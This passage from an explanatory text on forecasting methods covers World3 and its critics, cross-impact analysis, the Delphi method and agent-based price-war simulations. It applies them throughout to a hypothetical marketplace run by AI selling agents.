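The best-known system dynamics model is World3, a model of the whole world that a team at MIT used for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome. It had five sectors: population, industry, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the main scenario, usually called "business as usual", population and industry grow until resources become scarce. Industry then has to spend more of its capital on extraction, leaving less for farming, services and new factories. Output falls, and then population falls too. When the team doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

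The team presented its 12 scenarios as illustrations of how the system behaves, and critics are wrong to say that it predicted collapse by 2000. But it did make predictions of a kind, such as the book's statement that without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest" (quoted in Nordhaus, 1992, *Lethal Model 2*).

The economist Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier world model in a 1973 paper subtitled "measurement without data". One complaint was that the model's link between living standards and birth rates did not match data from real countries. In *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), Ugo Bardi, a defender of *The Limits to Growth*, quotes Forrester's reply that Nordhaus had compared a single equation with data that many other variables also affected. When Forrester ran the complete model,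 its birth rates looked broadly like the real ones. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the individual equations were right.

The 1992 criticism is harder to answer because it concerns the structure of the model. Nordhaus built a much simpler growth model with fixed land and shrinking resources, and found that living standards declined in it too. Then Nordhaus added steady technological progress and allowed other inputs to replace scarce ones. With population growing at 1% a year and resource use shrinking by 0.5% a year, the growth rate of output per person became

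(h − 0.0025)/0.8,

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress. Without any progress, output per person falls by about 0.3% a year. Anything above 0.25% a year makes it rise indefinitely, and the historical rate in developed countries was between 1% and 2%. One changed assumption therefore turned permanent decline into permanent growth.

The World3 team ran many sensitivity tests, such as doubling resources or farm yields, and most still ended in collapse. Nordhaus replied that none of these tests changed the assumptions that made collapse inevitable. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) similarly argues that the model's design makes every growth-based path end in collapse. Some of the original scenarios did assume a great deal of new technology, but the criticism is that they did not let progress continue year after year, as it has for two centuries. Nordhaus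 also conceded that only evidence about the real economy could settle whether growth would end, and that critics would be wrong to call collapse impossible.

### Comparing World3 with the data

Turner (2008) compared the 1972 scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000, a fair test because the team had calibrated the model only on earlier years. The business-as-usual scenario fitted well. By 2000, its figure for food per person was within about 5% of the real one, and its figure for industrial output per person was within 15%. Its population figure was also very close, but only because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out, so checking the total alone would have missed both errors. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison to about forty years and again found that business as usual fitted well.

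These are impressive results for such an old model, but they come from the part of the scenario in which nearly everything was still growing. Simply extending the trends of 1970 would probably have got many of the same quantities roughly right. The distinctive claim of *The Limits to Growth* is about what happens after the peak, and the data provided little evidence about that.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, shows how much this matters. Herrington compared ten variables with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model and counted how often each scenario came closest, allowing ties:

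| Scenario | What happens | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Double resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very fast technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| New technology and a deliberate end to growth | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

The two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, so the data could not distinguish a collapse from a fairly gentle decline. The model also predicted levels much more accurately than rates of change. Under business as usual, its latest population figure was 6% too low, but its figure for the change over the previous five years was off by 42%. For food per person, the errors were 15% and 342%. Accurate levels are therefore not enough for a forecaster near a turning point, who needs to know where things are heading.

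World3's projected dates have been inaccurate. According to Nordhaus, the main scenario in the 1992 update of *The Limits to Growth* showed food per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40% over three decades. Twenty years after that projected peak, Turner found that food per person was still rising. The same scenario put the peak of industrial output per person at around 2010. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) found slower growth in its index of industrial production but no turning point yet.

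Nebel and colleagues also adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight sets of data, mostly covering 50 years. This reduced the total error by 18%, and the model still overshot and collapsed, now between 2024 and 2030. But some of the new parameters are hard to believe. The adjustment raised the share of working-age people in the labour force from 75% to 102%, and one estimate of how long industrial equipment lasts from 2 years to 15. The fit for food and human welfare got worse. With so many parameters to adjust, a computer can reduce the total error by making one part of the model unrealistic to compensate for another.

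Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak, and they consider the model's relationships valid only while growth continues. A more basic problem is that accurate data on the world's physical limits do not exist, and fitting the model to past growth cannot supply them. For this reason, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which recalibrated the model with data from 1995 to 2012, did not assess overshoot.

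So World3 has predicted broad trends well and dates poorly, and its central prediction remains untested. Even a pattern such as overshoot depends on the equations being roughly right. Nordhaus showed this with a tiny model of population and food production. Depending on two parameters, its output could grow smoothly, rise and fall in regular cycles, or fluctuate chaotically. For the marketplace, the prediction that hiring will lag behind errors is fairly safe because it follows from a delay the operator can measure, but a prediction that the backlog will reach 52,000 on a particular day deserves much less trust.

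### Models about AI, and models built by AI

Ðula and colleagues used system dynamics to study people working with AI. Their model follows a worker, such as a programmer, who can do tasks alone or with an automated agent. Its stocks include unfinished tasks and the hours a week the worker spends on each way of working. Heavy workloads lead the worker to use the agent more, and good performance builds trust, which also increases use. The model has seven feedback loops, five balancing and two reinforcing.

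In the model, a less efficient agent could outperform a more efficient one, because workers' trust limited how much they used an agent. In some scenarios, low initial trust led to more use later. A manager who looked only at an agent's speed on test tasks would miss both possibilities. But the model can't be used to estimate how likely they are in a particular office, because its emotional quantities have no measured scale and Ðula and colleagues designed it to reproduce behaviour already reported in the literature. It is most useful for deciding what to measure when a firm introduces an agent.

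The model also deals with one worker at a time. In the marketplace, it could help explain why a seller gives an agent more and more control, but it wouldn't show what happens when ten thousand sellers do so and their agents respond to each other.

AI can also help build system dynamics models. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 language models 42 tests. In 24 of them, the language model had to turn written statements about causes into a causal diagram. The statements used made-up nouns so that it had to rely on the text rather than on what it already knew. In the other 18, it had to explain the American Revolution or road rage while following instructions, such as to include at least eight feedback loops.

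OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best, passing 92.9% of the tests. Many of the others did poorly, and the average score for turning text into diagrams was 49.6%. GPT-4o found every causal link, but when a sentence described two things falling together, it gave the arrow a minus sign instead of a plus. It made this mistake 14 times, and students often make it too.

Today's models are far more capable, so these scores are out of date, but the kind of error is still worth watching for. Of the 66 failures to follow instructions, 40 occurred because the model drew too few feedback loops, even though the researchers had already noticed this tendency and strengthened their instructions about feedback. A diagram with missing loops can look tidy while leaving out the feedback that system dynamics is meant to capture.

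The tests also covered only diagrams, not writing equations, estimating parameters or running a simulation. In the translation tests, the text already stated every cause. Deciding what causes what in a new marketplace is harder, especially if the people who know have never written it down. Schoenberg and colleagues warn that children, older people and communities with little internet access are poorly represented in the text AI learns from. The operator could reasonably let an AI draft the diagram, as long as sellers, buyers and reviewers can then point out wrong or missing arrows.

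### Common errors

The review-backlog model is useful partly because it is small enough for its faults to be visible. Its most serious fault is that it omits feedback loops. In the model, an unreviewed anomaly just sits in a queue, but in a real marketplace other agents would read the wrong price and react to it. If each unreviewed anomaly caused only one more every 100 days, a backlog of 52,000 would add 520 anomalies a day to the 800 already arriving, and the new ones would join the backlog and cause more. Balancing loops are missing too. For example, buyers who lose trust in prices might leave, and fewer purchases would mean fewer anomalies, but the operator would lose sales.

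Changing the parameters can't reveal a missing loop, as the argument over World3 showed. To find one, the modeller has to go back to the list of possible effects and check whether each omitted effect could feed into a stock. It also helps to have someone who disagrees with the model draw a rival diagram, and then see whether the two diagrams lead to different decisions.

Another common fault is to treat an assumed parameter as if it had been measured. The anomaly rate of one in 1,000 and the six-month hiring delay are both assumptions here. The anomaly rate changes the size of the backlog but not the fraction of work the team can cover. The hiring delay changes both. If the agents' share doubles every three months, the team would settle at 59% of the capacity it needs with a three-month delay and 27% with a 12-month delay. The operator should therefore measure its hiring delay first, which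 it can do from its own staff records before launch. It should also publish a range of results instead of a single projection, and say which parameters are guesses.

Because the model uses averages, it treats anomalies as a steady stream and leaves out correlated errors. At 800 a day, a 30-day month has 24,000 anomalies. If one faulty update caused them all in one morning, the monthly total would be the same, but a team able to review 800 a day would take a month to get through them, and wrong prices would stay up in the meantime. The model also has a single average seller, so it can't show that a large retailer might easily survive that month while a small one might go bankrupt. Modeling that difference requires a simulation with individual actors.

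## Cross-impact analysis

A system dynamics model tracks quantities that rise and fall, but many consequences of a deployment are events that either happen or don't, such as a regulator opening an investigation. Cross-impact analysis uses experts' judgments to estimate how much one such event would change the probability of another.

The futurists Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966. As Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method*, they wanted to know whether forecasts could draw on people's views of how future events interact. Their first version was a game called Future, and the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies. Each card described a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, the back of the card showed how it changed the chances of other events, for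 example raising one by 10% and cutting another by 15%. Players could also invest in an event to raise its probability. Sometimes the best way to bring about a desired event was to invest in a different one that made it more likely.

### The Gordon-Hayward procedure

Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. Analysts have since refined the details, but most of the steps are the same.

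They begin with a list of events, usually between 10 and 40. An influence that isn't on the list can't affect the result. The marketplace operator can take its events from the pruned list of possible effects, but it has to reword each one so that anyone could check later whether it happened. Three of them might be:

- **A, dominance:** at month 12, one family of AI models runs more than half of the agents.
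- **B, price collapse:** between months 12 and 24, prices in a major product category stay below the cost of supply for at least a day.
- **C, exit:** by month 24, at least a quarter of small sellers have left.

Next, experts estimate the probability of each event. They need to know whether to consider the event in isolation or to allow for the others. The first studies used isolated estimates, but Gordon finds it more elegant to allow for the other events. An expert estimating the probability of a price collapse would then already take into account the chance that one model family will dominate.

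The experts then go through the events in pairs and estimate the new probability of event n if event m occurs. These estimates fill a table called the cross-impact matrix. Analysts check that the estimates are compatible and send any contradictions back to the experts.

Finally, a program simulates the future thousands of times. In each run, it picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is lower than the event's probability, the event happens. The program then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events and repeats these steps until none remain. An event's new probability is the share of runs in which it happened.

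Analysts can then change a single judgment and run the program again. If the results barely change, the experts don't need to spend more time on that judgment. To test a policy, analysts change the probabilities it would directly affect and compare the two sets of results.

### Checking that the judgments fit together

Suppose a panel's average estimates give a probability of 0.6 that one family dominates, 0.3 that prices collapse, and 0.6 that prices collapse if one family dominates. These estimates are inconsistent, though each looks reasonable alone. Out of 100 possible futures, one family dominates in 60, and prices collapse in 60% of those, which makes 36. Yet the panel expects prices to collapse in only 30.

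The general rule comes from splitting the probability of B into two parts:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

The last probability must lie between 0 and 1, and this puts limits on the one the experts gave:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B)/P(A)

Here the lower limit is negative, so it rules nothing out, but the upper limit is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Even 0.5 would be an extreme answer, because it would mean that prices never collapse unless one family dominates.

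The panel can lower the conditional probability, raise the probability of a price collapse, or lower the probability of dominance. Only the experts can decide which of their estimates was wrong, and Gordon considers what they learn from deciding to be one of the method's main benefits.

Sometimes, however, no individual expert has made a mistake. Two experts could have produced the panel's averages like this:

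| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| P(B given A) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| P(A and B) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| P(B) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each expert's estimates are coherent, and the two experts agree on how likely the events are to happen together. The contradiction comes only from averaging the first two rows separately. It is safer to average the probability that both events happen and divide by the average probability of A, which gives 0.27/0.6 = 0.45.

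Choosing 0.45 also sets the probability of a price collapse without a dominant family at (0.3 − 0.27)/0.4 = 0.075, a number that nobody on the panel gave. This means that dominance makes a collapse six times as likely, and the analyst should ask the experts whether they believe that. If they think 0.2 is more realistic, the overall probability of a collapse has to rise from 0.3 to 0.35.

### Causes and evidence

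Estimates can stay within these limits and still be inconsistent. Gordon illustrates the method with five events in the chemical industry, including a sixfold growth in the use of plastics (probability 0.15) and more government intervention in innovation (probability 0.20). In the example, growth in plastics raises the probability of intervention to 0.30, but intervention lowers the probability of growth to 0.10. The first judgment implies that both events happen in 4.5% of futures (0.15 × 0.30), and the second implies 2% (0.20 × 0.10). They can't both be right as ordinary conditional probabilities, because if one event makes a second more likely, learning that the second has happened must also make the first more likely.

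The judgments make sense as statements about causes. More plastic could lead to public concern and then regulation, which could limit the use of plastic. But the question the experts answer can be about causes or about evidence, and the answers may differ.

An outsider who heard only that prices in the marketplace had collapsed should raise the probability that one model family dominated from 0.6 to 0.9, since 0.27/0.3 = 0.9. But the collapse might lead sellers to switch to other models, which would make dominance less likely afterwards.

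Dating the events solves most of this problem. Dominance is defined at month 12 and the price collapse can only come later, so the experts need to judge only how dominance affects the collapse. If the operator also wants to know whether sellers would switch models after a collapse, it can add the switch as a separate event with a later date.

### Running the marketplace example

Suppose the panel judges that the probability of small sellers leaving is 0.7 after a price collapse and 0.2 otherwise, and that dominance affects their departure only by making a collapse more likely. With three events in a fixed order, there is no need for a computer:

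P(C) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

The operator can now test a rule that prevents any one family from running more than half of the agents.

| | Price collapse | Small sellers leave |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 35% |
| The rule prevents dominance | 7.5% | 24% |
| One family is certain to dominate | 45% | 43% |

The rule cuts the risk of a price collapse by three-quarters but the risk to small sellers by only about a third, because many sellers might leave for other reasons. An operator that cares mainly about small sellers would therefore need an additional measure.

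This test assumes that dominance causes price collapses. If very fast growth caused both, a rule about model families would help less than the table suggests. Experts' conditional probabilities don't distinguish between these possibilities unless someone asks the experts what they think causes the collapses.

Larger matrices need the program, but two of its features can distort the results. The first is that it decides events in random order. In the chemical example, the experts' matrix doubles the probability of declining returns on research, from 0.20 to 0.40, if government intervention increases. But when Gordon made the intervention certain and ran the program, the probability rose only to 0.29. The other sizeable effects in the two test runs were also about half their original strength, probably because the program decided the affected event before the intervention in half of the runs.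 Deciding events in date order avoids this.

The second problem is double counting. Gordon's program works with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for an event of probability p. A price collapse raises the probability that small sellers leave from 0.35 to 0.7, which multiplies the odds by 4.33, from 0.54 to 2.33. Dominance on its own raises the probability from 0.35 to 0.425, which multiplies the odds by 1.37. When both events happen, the program multiplies the odds by both factors and gets a probability of 0.76. The correct probability is 0.7, because dominance affects sellers only through the collapse, so the program has counted the same effect twice.

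To correct this, experts would have to judge what happens when two events occur together, but the number of questions is already a problem without these judgments. With n events, experts must judge n(n − 1) ordered pairs, or 90 for 10 events, 380 for 20 and 1,560 for 40. At two minutes per judgment, 20 events would take an expert more than 12 hours. Gordon writes of the 40-event version that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Asking how each pair of events would jointly affect each third event would add 360 questions for 10 events and 3,420 for 20.

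The marketplace operator could sensibly start with about 10 events and leave out pairs where the second event comes before the first. If all the events happen in a known order, this cuts the number of questions from 90 to 45. The operator can then spend the time saved on the few combinations that matter most to its decision.

### Cross-impact balance

Few experts can confidently say whether a probability is 0.45 or 0.5, so some versions of the method use rougher judgments. Intelligence analysts may mark each relationship as enhancing, inhibiting or absent. The matrix can also contain variables instead of events. *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices* (Hilborn, 1974) describes how resource scientists listed all the important variables in a system along both sides of the matrix.

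Cross-impact balance, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's version of cross-impact analysis, uses scores instead of probabilities to find self-consistent scenarios, which are combinations of conditions that support one another. Experts typically score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The invented matrix below applies this to the marketplace, using three conditions that each have two possible outcomes.

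| Influence of this condition | on one model family dominating | on prices being erratic | on buyers leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family dominates | | +3 | 0 |
| Models are varied | | −2 | 0 |
| Prices are erratic | −1 | | +3 |
| Prices are steady | +1 | | −2 |
| Buyers leave | +2 | +1 | |
| Buyers stay | 0 | −1 | |

The scores reflect assumptions about how people and agents respond. One assumption is that a dominant model family makes prices erratic because its agents all make the same mistakes. Erratic prices then drive buyers away and lead a few sellers to try another model. When buyers leave, the remaining sellers compete harder and choose whichever agent has been earning the most, which favours the dominant family.

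To test a scenario, the analyst adds up each column across the three rows that describe it. A positive total favours the condition at the top of the column, and a negative one favours its opposite. The scenario is self-consistent if the totals favour the conditions it started with.

The operator presumably hopes for varied models, steady prices and buyers who stay. Those rows give totals of +1 for models, −3 for prices and −2 for buyers. The totals for prices and buyers fit the scenario, but the total for models favours a dominant family. While prices are steady, sellers have no reason to avoid the most profitable model, so the variety that keeps prices steady gradually disappears.

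Only one of the eight possible scenarios is self-consistent. In it, one family dominates, prices are erratic and buyers leave. The totals for these three outcomes are +1, +4 and +3 respectively, so the dominance of one family is the weakest part of the scenario. If erratic prices put sellers off the dominant family more strongly, with a score of −3 instead of −1, none of the eight scenarios would be self-consistent and the marketplace would keep shifting between them.

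The operator can also use the balance method to test its rule against dominance. If the rule adds −3 to the first column, the scenario the operator hopes for becomes the only self-consistent one. This result is more encouraging than the probability table's, but the table estimated how likely small sellers were to leave within two years, while the balance method looks for conditions that would last once they were in place.

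A self-consistent scenario may still be unlikely, and an inconsistent one can last for months while the system changes. The scores also have no units, and adding them up assumes that two weak influences can outweigh a strong one. However, the method scales well. Ten conditions with three possible states each make 59,049 scenarios, far too many for a person to check but easy for a computer.

### Uses and accuracy

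Businesses and governments have used cross-impact analysis for decades. Gordon's examples include a 1974 study for the Paris Airport Authority that looked at air traffic up to 1990. They also include a 1990 experiment in which panellists in Geneva and Frankfurt considered the future of the European car industry up to 2000. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) applied the method to the future of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in an analysis published in 1978.

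These cases show that organizations found the method usable, but Gordon doesn't report how accurate the forecasts were. The periods they covered have long since passed, so anyone with the original matrices could compare them with what happened. Gordon also points out that the method assumes people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones, which was still unproved in 1994. If they don't, a larger matrix may only add more errors.

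The method is easier to defend as a way to improve people's reasoning. It makes them spell out chains of causes and re-examine their beliefs when they find a contradiction or a surprising result. The method can also add sudden events to another model. In 1975, John Stover combined it with system dynamics to simulate the economy of Uruguay, and Gordon considers this kind of combination one of the most promising. For instance, each run of the marketplace's review-backlog model could include a chance that one model family dominates and that a faulty update produces a month's worth of errors in a morning.

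### The Delphi method

The results depend on the experts' judgments, and groups of experts often defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. The Delphi method, which Helmer and others developed at the RAND Corporation, is meant to prevent this. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and can change their own. Organisers usually repeat this once or twice. Brown (1968) presented the method in *Delphi Process* as a way to elicit expert opinion, and by 1970 forecasters were using it to fill in cross-impact matrices. Enzer (1970) called the two "an effective combination" in *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques*.

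*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study of AI risks, including those from interacting agents. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each of 24 categories of risk over a five-year period, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

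Experts rated the risks under two scenarios. In one, organizations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and in the other they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Expertise in multi-agent risks, which include conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI agents, was reported by 109 experts.

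Without additional measures, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Multi-agent risks were not among the five with the highest expected severity. With pragmatic measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of the other 19, including multi-agent risks, at between 5% and 10%.

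These figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The panel's typical estimates of harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but its sharpest disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe was.

More discussion could settle some disagreements but not others. After reading other experts' comments, one participant changed their rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to multi-agent risks from "minimally" to "highly", citing the many tutoring, writing and grading tools now in use. Experts also disagreed about whether the companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues regard this as mostly a question of values, which more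 data would not resolve.

### Why ratings of single risks are not enough

The operator or a regulator could use the study's probabilities to fill only the column of initial probabilities in a cross-impact matrix. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how one catastrophe would change the chances of another, and they warn readers not to combine the 18 figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen.

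Rating risks individually leaves out how they are related. Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they always occur together, the chance is 10%, but all 18 catastrophes happen at once. The individual ratings are the same in both cases, so planners can't tell from them whether to protect against many separate failures or look for whatever connects them.

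This gap matters especially for multi-agent risks. One participant in the study described them as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If that is right, rating them in isolation will miss most of their importance. In a cross-impact matrix, such a catalyst could have a modest probability but a row of large effects on other events. This catalytic role might also help explain why a different group of experts, in *Expert Survey* (2025), consistently ranked research on multi-agent interactions highly, although the two surveys asked different questions.

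Filling in the rest of the matrix for 24 risks would take 552 judgments. The categories would also need rewriting, because "competitive dynamics" is not an event that either happens or doesn't by a certain date. Some categories overlap. Using AI to make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so asking how one affects the other would make little sense. A smaller study could test the catalyst idea directly by describing one specific multi-agent failure and asking how much it would change the chances of a specific event from each of the other 23 categories, which would take 23 judgments.

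## Agent-based simulation with programmed rules

Unlike a system dynamics model or a cross-impact matrix, an agent-based simulation contains individual actors, such as sellers and buyers. The modeller gives each actor rules for what to do in each situation, and a computer applies the rules repeatedly as the actors respond to each other. The overall result can be surprising because the modeller doesn't specify it.

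The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970. In a common version, two groups live on a grid with some empty squares. An actor stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to an empty square. Every actor would be content in a well-mixed town, but a typical run ends with about 70% of an average actor's neighbours belonging to its own group. Each move leaves the old neighbourhood with one fewer member of the mover's group, which can push another member below 30% and make it move too. The model shows that segregation can happen without anyone wanting it. It doesn't explain why any particular city is segregated, since discrimination by landlords and lenders could produce the same pattern.

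Small changes to the rules, the network (here, which squares count as neighbouring) or the order in which actors move can greatly change the result. *Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) describes a game for 10 to 40 people in which each player picks two others, A and B, and tries to keep A between themselves and B. The players mill about. If each player instead tries to stand between A and B, the group almost immediately gathers into a tight cluster.

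### Building and documenting a model

The modeller starts with a question and the real patterns the simulation should reproduce. The modeller then lists the kinds of actor and writes their rules, using records of real behaviour where they exist, and decides which actors can see or deal with each other and who acts first. The simulation is run many times with different random numbers, because a single run may be a fluke. If the results match the known patterns, the modeller can change one rule and compare the results.

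Early models were hard to check because modellers described them in their own ways and often left things out. In 2006, ecologists proposed a standard format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details). *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version, which has seven elements. The right-hand column shows what the marketplace operator might write.

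| Element | What the modeller must document | Marketplace entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question, and the real patterns for judging the model | Could prices fall below cost? The model should reproduce how often prices changed before launch. |
| Entities, state variables and scales | The kinds of actor, what can vary about them, and the units of time and space | Sellers have a cost, a price and some cash. Buyers compare a certain number of sellers. Each step is one hour. |
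| Process overview and scheduling | Who does what, in what order | Sellers reprice, then buyers buy, then cash balances change. |
| Design concepts | How the model handles 11 issues, such as learning and chance | The price level results from sellers' rules, but the modeller fixes their costs. |
| Initialization | The starting state | Ten sellers all charge $1.50. |
| Input data | Outside data that the model uses as it runs | Daily wholesale costs |
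| Submodels | Every rule in full | "Set the price 1% below the lowest one on the site." |

This description should let a reader rebuild the model without seeing the code, and it usually takes five to ten pages or more. Grimm and colleagues find that modellers often describe the model as they imagine it and leave out details of the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." A complete description makes a model repeatable, but the model's rules may still be wrong.

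### A price war

Suppose that ten sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1.00 to supply. All of them start at $1.50. In each round, every seller looks up the lowest price on the site and sets its own price 1% below that. They all act at the same moment, so each round cuts the lowest price by 1%. After n rounds it is

1.50 × 0.99^n,

which falls below 1.00 once n exceeds ln 1.5/(−ln 0.99), or about 40.3. The price is therefore just above cost in round 40 and below it in round 41. If sellers undercut by 5%, it falls below cost in round 8.

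Sellers have used rules much like this one. *Shopbots and Pricebots*, by Greenwald and Kephart, describes an online bookseller of the 1990s whose program checked a book's price at three rivals and then undercut the cheapest, typically by 1% of the retail price. The rule in the example, like the selling program in the Flash Crash, has no check on whether the price makes sense.

The sellers take 41 weeks to fall below cost if they reprice weekly, which gives the operator most of a year to notice, but only 41 hours if they reprice hourly. An hourly price war that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would reach that point at 11 a.m. on Sunday, before anyone was back at work.

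The update order matters just as much. If the ten sellers act in turn, each responding to the latest prices, every round contains ten cuts instead of one. The 41st cut then comes in round 5, after about five hours of hourly repricing. The description "each seller undercuts the lowest price every hour" fits both programs. This is why an ODD description includes the schedule as well as the rules. The operator would have to check which schedule is closer to how its site works.

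Following individual sellers also shows which ones fail first. Suppose that an undercutting seller sells 100 units an hour and that the price keeps falling by 1% an hour after it drops below cost. A seller with $1,000 runs out of money in about two days, and one with $10,000 runs out in nearly eight. The second seller has ten times as much cash but lasts only about four times as long, because the loss on each sale keeps growing.

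### How many sellers each buyer sees

Now suppose one of the ten sellers refuses to go below $1.00. If every buyer sees all ten prices, this seller sells nothing once the others are below cost, and its refusal doesn't slow the price war. It survives only if it can pay its rent and wages until the others run out of money. If each buyer sees just one seller, chosen at random, the seller keeps a tenth of the buyers and still covers the cost of supply.

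With five such sellers out of ten, the effect is more gradual. A buyer pays at least $1.00 only if every seller the buyer sees has this limit.

| Sellers each buyer sees | Buyers who see only sellers with a limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0% |

In *Shopbot Economics*, Kephart and Greenwald (2001) worked out how the prices set by profit-maximising sellers depend on how many sellers each buyer compares. Sellers all charge the monopoly price if every buyer looks at only one seller, and competition drives the price down to cost if every buyer compares at least two. If there are buyers of both kinds, prices vary from seller to seller. AI buying agents that compare every listing would therefore change the market even if no seller changed its pricing rule.

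Greenwald and Kephart's earlier simulation in *Shopbots and Pricebots* shows how this works with five sellers and 1,000 buyers. Of the buyers, 75% compared all the sellers' prices and 25% picked a seller at random. The product cost 0.50, and buyers would pay up to 1.00. The prices below are 0.50 higher to match the marketplace's figures, and raising the cost by the same amount leaves profits unchanged. In one version, each seller chose the price that would earn it the most if its rivals kept theirs. The sellers undercut each other in tiny steps from $1.50 to about $1.03, then one jumped back to $1.50. The others followed, and the cycle repeated.

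The jump happens because a seller earns more by charging $1.50 than by being the cheapest at a price below $1.03. The cheapest seller gets the 75% of buyers who compare prices and a fifth of the rest, or 80% altogether. At $1.03 it makes just over 3 cents on each sale, which averages 2.5 cents per buyer in the market. A seller charging $1.50 loses everyone who compares prices and gets only 5% of buyers, but it makes 50 cents on each, which also averages 2.5 cents.

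If w is the share of buyers who compare all the sellers, the price war ends at

1.00 + 0.50 × (1 − w)/(1 − w + 5w).

If only AI agents compared every seller, prices would fall no lower than about $1.40 at launch, when agents make 5% of purchases. The lowest price would be $1.22 if the operator held the agents' share at 20%, and $1.02 at 80%. People compare prices too, so the real change would be smaller, but sellers would still lose most of their margin at the bottom of each cycle. Buyers would gain from the lower prices, which matters when counting a small seller's closure as a harm.

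### Different rules in the same market

Greenwald and Kephart also simulated sellers that had no information about buyers or rivals. Each one kept moving its price in the same direction until its profit fell, then reversed. Although nobody had programmed them to collude, these sellers ended up close to the highest price buyers would pay. They earned about 84% of what a perfect cartel would have earned, compared with 52% for the sellers in the repeating price wars.

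This happens because, when two sellers take turns undercutting each other, each has the lowest price about half the time. Their market shares stay roughly the same, so their profit depends mainly on the price, and they learn to raise it. This is the third chain on the operator's pruned list, in which agents learn that undercutting isn't profitable.

The same kind of market can produce a collapse, a repeating cycle or something close to a cartel, depending on a rule the modeller chose. The operator should look at its own price records before trusting any of these results. For instance, it could check what each agent does in the hour after a rival undercuts it.

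Greenwald and Kephart also let one seller in the price-war version change its price five times as often as the others, and it earned about three times as much as each rival. Every seller therefore has a reason to reprice more often, and Greenwald and Kephart warn that the resulting flood of price checks could overload the sites that supply the prices. A limit on how often sellers may reprice would remove the faster seller's advantage, and the operator could test such a limit in the simulation before imposing it.

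### The Nasdaq model

One of the most ambitious early tests of the method concerned a similar form of undercutting. In 1998 Nasdaq hired BiosGroup, a Santa Fe consultancy, to build a simulation of its market. According to CIO Insight's *Case Study* (2003), Nasdaq's president originally wanted to know how to stop the dot-com bubble from growing. The model didn't provide an answer, but it was useful for studying a planned change to the tick size, the smallest step by which a quoted price can change. In 2001 Nasdaq cut the tick from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent.

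*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a model that Outkin built with Vince Darley and others. In it, investors trade a single stock with each other and with market makers, the dealers who offer to buy and sell at any time. The stock's true value changes at random, and investors receive only an imprecise signal of it. Some investors compare the signal with the price, while others follow price trends. Market makers use fixed strategies or learn new ones, and when an actor goes bankrupt, another strategy replaces it. The team had access to Nasdaq's records of which dealer made which trade, and for some simple strategies the model reproduced real dealers' behaviour with a precision of 60% to 70%.

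The team was especially interested in "parasitic" strategies, in which a trader waits for someone else to make an offer and then makes a slightly better one, getting the trade without estimating what the stock is worth. The new tick reduced the minimum price improvement a parasite had to offer from 6.25 cents to one cent. In the simulation, having many parasites and a small tick made prices follow the stock's true value less closely.

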